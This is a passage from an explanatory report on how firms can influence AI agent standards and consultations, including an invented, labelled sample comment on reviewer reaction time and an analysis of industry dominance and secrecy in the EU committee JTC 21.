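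Singapore's IMDA asked organisations for feedback and case studies when it launched its framework for agents, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted. The case studies in version 1.5 show that IMDA uses them. A company can contribute by describing what it did and what happened, without knowing any clause numbers. The published cases leave out the mistakes that reviewers missed, so a company would help readers most by including its own.

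Regulators' consultations are worth answering when the resulting guidance will apply directly to the company. For example, the ICO's planned code on automated decisions will affect British lenders and employers more than most voluntary standards will. Short answers to the few questions a company knows something about are better than vague answers to every question.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The EU AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. Small businesses get priority access, which is free apart from exceptional costs. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it can still be liable if it harms someone. Taking part in a sandbox is far more work than submitting a comment, so it makes sense only for a company that already has a product to test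 and a legal question about it. Sandbox tests influence the rules indirectly, through what the regulator learns.

The routes compare roughly as follows. The times are estimates.

| Route | Who can take part | Money | Time | Open in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST consultations | Anyone | Free | 1 to 3 days per comment | Agent identity (no deadline), attacks on agents (to 18 December), uplift (to 22 February) |
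| Comments through BSI or DIN | Anyone with an interest | Free online | 1 to 2 days per comment | The German period for prEN 18229-3 has closed |
| National committee | Experts, usually nominated by an organisation | Free at BSI, usually over €1,000 a year at DIN | 6 to 12 days a year | Applications at any time |
| ISO/IEC or CEN-CENELEC working group | Experts nominated by a national body | National fee, plus any travel | 20 days a year or more | Early work on ISO/IEC 25880 |
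| IEEE | Anyone in many groups | Up to a few hundred dollars a year for an individual vote; more for company membership | 10 days a year or more | Depends on the project |
| IETF | Any individual | Free by email, fees for meetings | 10 days a year or more | Mailing lists |
| OpenID Foundation | Anyone who signs the agreement | Free to contribute, membership fee to vote | 10 days a year or more | Working groups |
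| Agentic AI Foundation | Anyone for proposals, members for governance | Free to propose, membership fee for governance | A day to report a problem, much more for a proposal | MCP's GitHub pages |
| IMDA case study | Organisations that use agents | Free | 2 to 4 days | Ask IMDA |
| Regulatory sandbox | Companies the regulator accepts | Usually free | Several months | Depends on the country |

### How to write a useful comment

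A committee may have to resolve hundreds of comments in a few meetings. For each one, its members need to find the passage, understand the problem and agree on new wording. Standard comment templates therefore have fields for the clause, the type of comment (general, technical or editorial), the reason and the proposed change.

A committee can't easily act on the comment "The rules on reaction time are unclear and will burden small businesses", because even members who agree would have to find the clause, guess the problem and write the solution themselves.

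Here is a better comment. **This example is invented**, including the company, all the figures and the clause, which is not from prEN 18229-3. The company runs an agent that cancels and moves appointments for dental practices. Staff have ten minutes to block each cancellation before it takes effect.

| Part | Invented comment |
|---|---|
| Clause | 7.3, first sentence: "The person responsible shall have sufficient time to intervene before an action takes effect." |
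| Type | Technical |
| Problem | "Sufficient time" cannot be tested. We gave reviewers ten minutes, which seemed generous. Over six weeks, during opening hours, they failed to answer 96 of 412 requests in that time. Twelve of those 96 cancellations were wrong. Reviewers answered 392 of the 412 requests (95%) within 50 minutes. |
| Proposed change | Replace the sentence with: "Where an action can be delayed, the time to intervene shall be at least the time within which reviewers answered 95% of requests in a test under normal workload. Time when no reviewer is on duty shall not count." |

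The evidence shows that a company can follow the original clause in good faith and still give its reviewers too little time. The replacement gives a method instead of a fixed number of minutes, so it can apply to many kinds of agent. For this company, the window would grow from 10 to 50 minutes. The words "where an action can be delayed" exclude systems that must act immediately, such as card fraud checks.

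A committee could still object that reviewers who click yes without reading answer quickly, so a careless team would get a shorter window than a careful one. The company could address this by planting errors in the test and requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of them. The figures also come from a single company, so they wouldn't justify a 95% threshold for everyone. It is best to admit this in the comment and offer the method as a starting point, because committee members will notice the weakness anyway.

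### A plan for a firm of 50 people

If the appointments company has 50 employees and can spare one for two days a month, it should choose someone who works with the agent and its reviewers every week. A lawyer can check the final text but is unlikely to know why reviewers miss the ten-minute deadline.

The firm should pick one subject and use the same evidence several times. In 2027 the work could look like this:

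| Period | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Sign up for updates from the national body and NIST. Measure how long approvals take and how many planted errors reviewers catch | 6 |
| April to June | Send NCCoE a two-page comment on linking approvals to the right person. Apply to join the national committee | 6 |
| July to September | Attend the first committee meetings and write a comment for the next edition of the European oversight standard | 6 |
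| October to December | Turn the figures into a case study for IMDA or an answer to a regulator. Check how the committee dealt with the comment | 6 |

The firm should let the NIST deadline of 18 December pass, since it has no figures yet and probably no expert on attacks. It should also avoid joining an international working group in the first year, because that could use up all 24 days. Training can save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standard Drafters* (2026), for example, covers the enquiry and the formal vote. If a deadline for an important draft falls in March, the employee should move days to it from elsewhere in the plan.

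Law firms often recommend taking part early. Pillsbury (2026) argues that institutions can help shape standards before the standards affect purchasing requirements and supervision. That is plausible, but Pillsbury also sells help with submissions. A firm of 50 can test the claim cheaply by taking part for a year. If by then the committee has rejected or ignored all the firm's comments and the employee has learned nothing useful for the business, the firm should go back to reading drafts and commenting occasionally.

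Trade associations can do most of the rest. They are better placed to follow a dozen organisations at once, answer long consultations and send people to international meetings. They can also argue about general policy. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, for example, asked NIST for voluntary guidance that doesn't favour a particular technology, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, and a small bank repeating this would have added little. Associations can also work together, as two did in Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. In Europe, the EU-funded association Small Business Standards sends experts to committees on behalf of small firms.

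Seats on official advisory bodies are also usually best left to associations and larger companies, although there are exceptions. In November 2026, the forum that advises the Commission on the AI Act elected an executive of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics company, as one of its two chairs (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The firm itself should collect evidence from its reviewers, because no association has that evidence, and comment on clauses where its interests differ from those of the association's other members. For example, an association that includes the firm's software supplier may prefer a vague rule on reaction time, because a precise one would force the supplier to redesign its product.

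## Who influences the standards and what participation changes

A supplier that wants a vague rule on reaction time is much more likely to be represented on the committee that writes the rule than a patient whose appointment an agent wrongly cancels.

### Who sits on the committees

JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, doesn't publish a list of its members. A campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying therefore compiled its own. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee on their profiles. They added people whom others' posts described as members, and a few from sources such as conference biographies. This gave them 143 names:

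| Who the person works for | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

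The count is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at over 200, so the researchers probably missed more than a quarter of them. Consultants have a stronger reason than civil servants to advertise a committee seat on LinkedIn, because they sell their expertise, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some groups report their membership more than others.

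JTC 21 surveyed its members in spring 2025, and 146 of the 195 eligible people replied, according to the February 2026 issue of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The European Commission later cited the survey as evidence that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was in the majority.

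The two results may describe much the same committee. A self-employed consultant could count as an independent in the survey and as a consultancy in the campaigners' table. If all 24 people from consultancies were counted as non-industry, the non-industry share in the table would rise from 45% to 62%. The right classification depends on whom the consultants work for, and they don't have to declare their clients publicly. The survey also leaves out 49 people who didn't reply. If most of them work in industry, the survey's non-industry majority could disappear.

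The national committees are at least as important, because they decide how each country votes. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. That is only an anecdote, but Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, described something similar on the record.

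The number of seats a group holds is only a rough measure of its influence. An official on one national committee said that about 20 people really follow the work and at most five write the text, so one persistent expert from a consumer group may achieve more than ten company representatives who rarely speak.

Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, largely accepted the criticism about resources. He told the campaigners that large corporations typically have an advantage over non-profits "even when the latter mobilise everything they can", and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. He had also published an overview of the committee's projects in 2024, which is unusual for a standards committee.

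### The arguments over business influence

Companies that run agents know how oversight fails in practice. Only OpenAI's staff, for example, could explain why they let a test continue after an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. A standards committee without people from these companies might require a person to approve every action, and reviewers would soon click yes without reading. Providers can also ignore a voluntary standard they find unworkable.

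The European Commission similarly argues that writing the standards requires technical expertise from industry, and that private companies are their main users. It rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument against excluding companies but a weak one for keeping their names secret, since a committee could publish each member's employer without removing anyone.

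The main argument against business influence is that companies can weaken duties they will have to meet. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, explained to Corporate Europe Observatory how this can happen without open pressure. Drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. For example, a supplier whose agent already displays a warning about automation bias might propose that such a warning is enough.

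Influence can also begin at the international level. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that CEN and ISO have agreed to avoid duplicate work, and that ISO takes the lead when experts already agree on an approach. Civil society has less access to ISO, since the organisations with a right to join European committees have no automatic right to join ISO's.

The best-documented dispute concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An anonymous expert who sat on both the international and European committees told the campaigners that large US technology companies pushed to use it for the AI Act's quality management requirements. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard. The standard deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company using the international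 definition of risk could have weighed harm to rejected job applicants against its own profit.

The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, prEN 18286. The dispute delayed that work by more than a year. The dispute supports the claim that companies try to shape standards in their own interest, but shows that the Commission can stop them, because it decides whether to cite the finished text.

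That check would probably catch vague clauses more easily than lenient ones. The Commission's criteria include clear wording and reproducible tests, so it could well object to a clause that gives reviewers "sufficient time". It would find it harder to reject a clear but lenient test, such as one that a reviewer passes by catching a fifth of planted errors, because Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate.

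Closed drafting makes such leniency hard to trace. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents internal, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about who else took part or whom they represent. The Commission says the committee's online platform shows it which national bodies appointed the experts, but not who employs them. If a later draft weakened the clause on reaction time, outsiders would have no reliable way to find out who had asked for the change.

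### What comments have changed

It is hard to document a case in which a particular comment changed a particular clause. For the human oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, it is too early to compare the text before and after the public enquiry. The closest documented case is prEN 18286, the quality management standard:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Committee members send over 1,100 comments on an early draft |
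| October 2025 to January 2026 | The public enquiry brings 1,288 comments, and the draft fails the vote |
| March 2026 | The committee schedules five days in London to discuss disputed replies to comments |
| October 2026 | The Commission announces that it has cited the finished standard |

The draft failed both tests that ETUC lists, because too few countries voted in favour and they represented too little of the population. The shortcut to publication requires a positive vote at this stage, so the national bodies' opposition blocked it. But ETUC doesn't compare the enquiry draft with the final standard. Anyone with both could list the differences, but still wouldn't know which comments had caused them.

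ETUC's reporting also leaves it unclear whether commenters' wording made a difference to two other changes. The draft on risk management received over 1,300 comments, and the committee decided to move the draft's catalogue of risks from an annex to a separate document, but the September issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) does not link the two. The working group on trustworthiness first split its standard in two because some topics were more advanced than others, and human oversight got its own part only later.

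Among frameworks for agents, Singapore's shows a clearer effect of participation, because version 1.5 added companies' case studies. However, adding an example is different from changing how strict a recommendation is.

The four comments on BSI's page for prEN 18229-3 in early August 2026 are weak evidence that few people are commenting on human oversight. BSI is only one national body, and it had published the draft less than a week before, whereas the 1,288 comments on quality management came from all the participating countries over 12 weeks. That total also doesn't show how many people took part, because a single organisation can send dozens of comments.

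### What keeps small firms and civil society out

ETUC described the business model of standards as "pay to play" in a presentation to committee officers, part of CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026). A company can recover the cost of taking part by selling products that meet the standard, but a trade union can't. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff to oversee all its standards work, which ranges from hairdressers' gloves to emergency stop buttons. Before joining a committee, it asks whether it can afford to stay for several years.

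Small firms that use agents face a similar problem. A dental practice might benefit from a better approval screen, but so would thousands of other practices that had spent nothing on the standard. Each practice can therefore rationally leave the work to someone else.

Access to documents takes time and sometimes money. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the committee's papers. People outside the committee may have to buy a draft once the comment period has closed.

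The wording of the standards is also a barrier. A recruiter may know why reviewers miss wrongful rejections but may not recognise that problem in a clause headed "Limitations on residual risk". Large companies employ people who have worked on standards for 20 years and know the procedures by heart.

EU law lets four organisations, representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, join any European technical committee and publish a formal opinion that every voter sees. But they have no vote, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) considers the opinion to have "limited teeth". To affect the result, ETUC would have to persuade the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and it doesn't have an expert in each. At national level, a survey for the European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) found that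 eight of 14 member states had no office or contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part.

Some outsiders still gain influence. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Some groups are also short of contributors. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport asked for more input to the working group on data and bias and invited suggestions by email, which costs a small firm almost nothing.

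### Funding, advice and access

The EU already pays for some participation. Its grants for standards work of all kinds average €1.65 million a year for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. The European Commission says this funding mostly offsets these groups' costs, but accepts that long projects and a lack of skills still hold them back.

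StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme, gives fellowships to individual European experts who work on digital standards. Its page on the human oversight draft lists three fellows. Two of them are convenors, who lead the work, so the funding reaches people with influence over the text. One of the convenors, Patrick Bezombes, is also JTC 21's vice-chair, so the programme does not fund only newcomers. ETUC reported in June 2025 that ANEC had used a foundation grant to set up a group of nine consumer professionals from eight countries and had begun preparing them to join the national committees, which hold the votes.

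The AI Act Advisory Forum, whose members include companies, civil society, academics, CEN and CENELEC, advises the Commission on matters including standards. One of its two chairs represents non-commercial interests. Uuk reported that in November 2026 the members discussed AI agents as a possible topic for future advice. The forum doesn't write standards or vote on them, and it started too late to influence the Commission's original 2023 request for AI standards. It could be more useful for the second edition of the oversight standard or a future request about agents.

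Access to finished standards has improved more than access to drafts. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of two non-profit organisations that had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys. The court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in reading them. The ruling threatens the income that standards bodies earn from sales. In December 2024, ISO and IEC sued to annul the Commission's decision to grant access to standards they own, according to ETUC (2025).

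The European Commission thinks the ruling applies to a standard only once the Official Journal cites it. That would now include the quality management standard but not the oversight standard, prEN 18229-3. A small firm could then read the oversight standard for free only after the chance to change that edition had passed. The European Ombudsman pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court also didn't decide whether the public may see minutes, agendas and lists of participants.

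Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, about the secrecy and the balance of interests in JTC 21. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November 2026, which its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises. It was satisfied that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more transparency. Publishing members' employers, consultants' clients and the committee's reply to each comment would address most of the complaint without removing any company from the committee.
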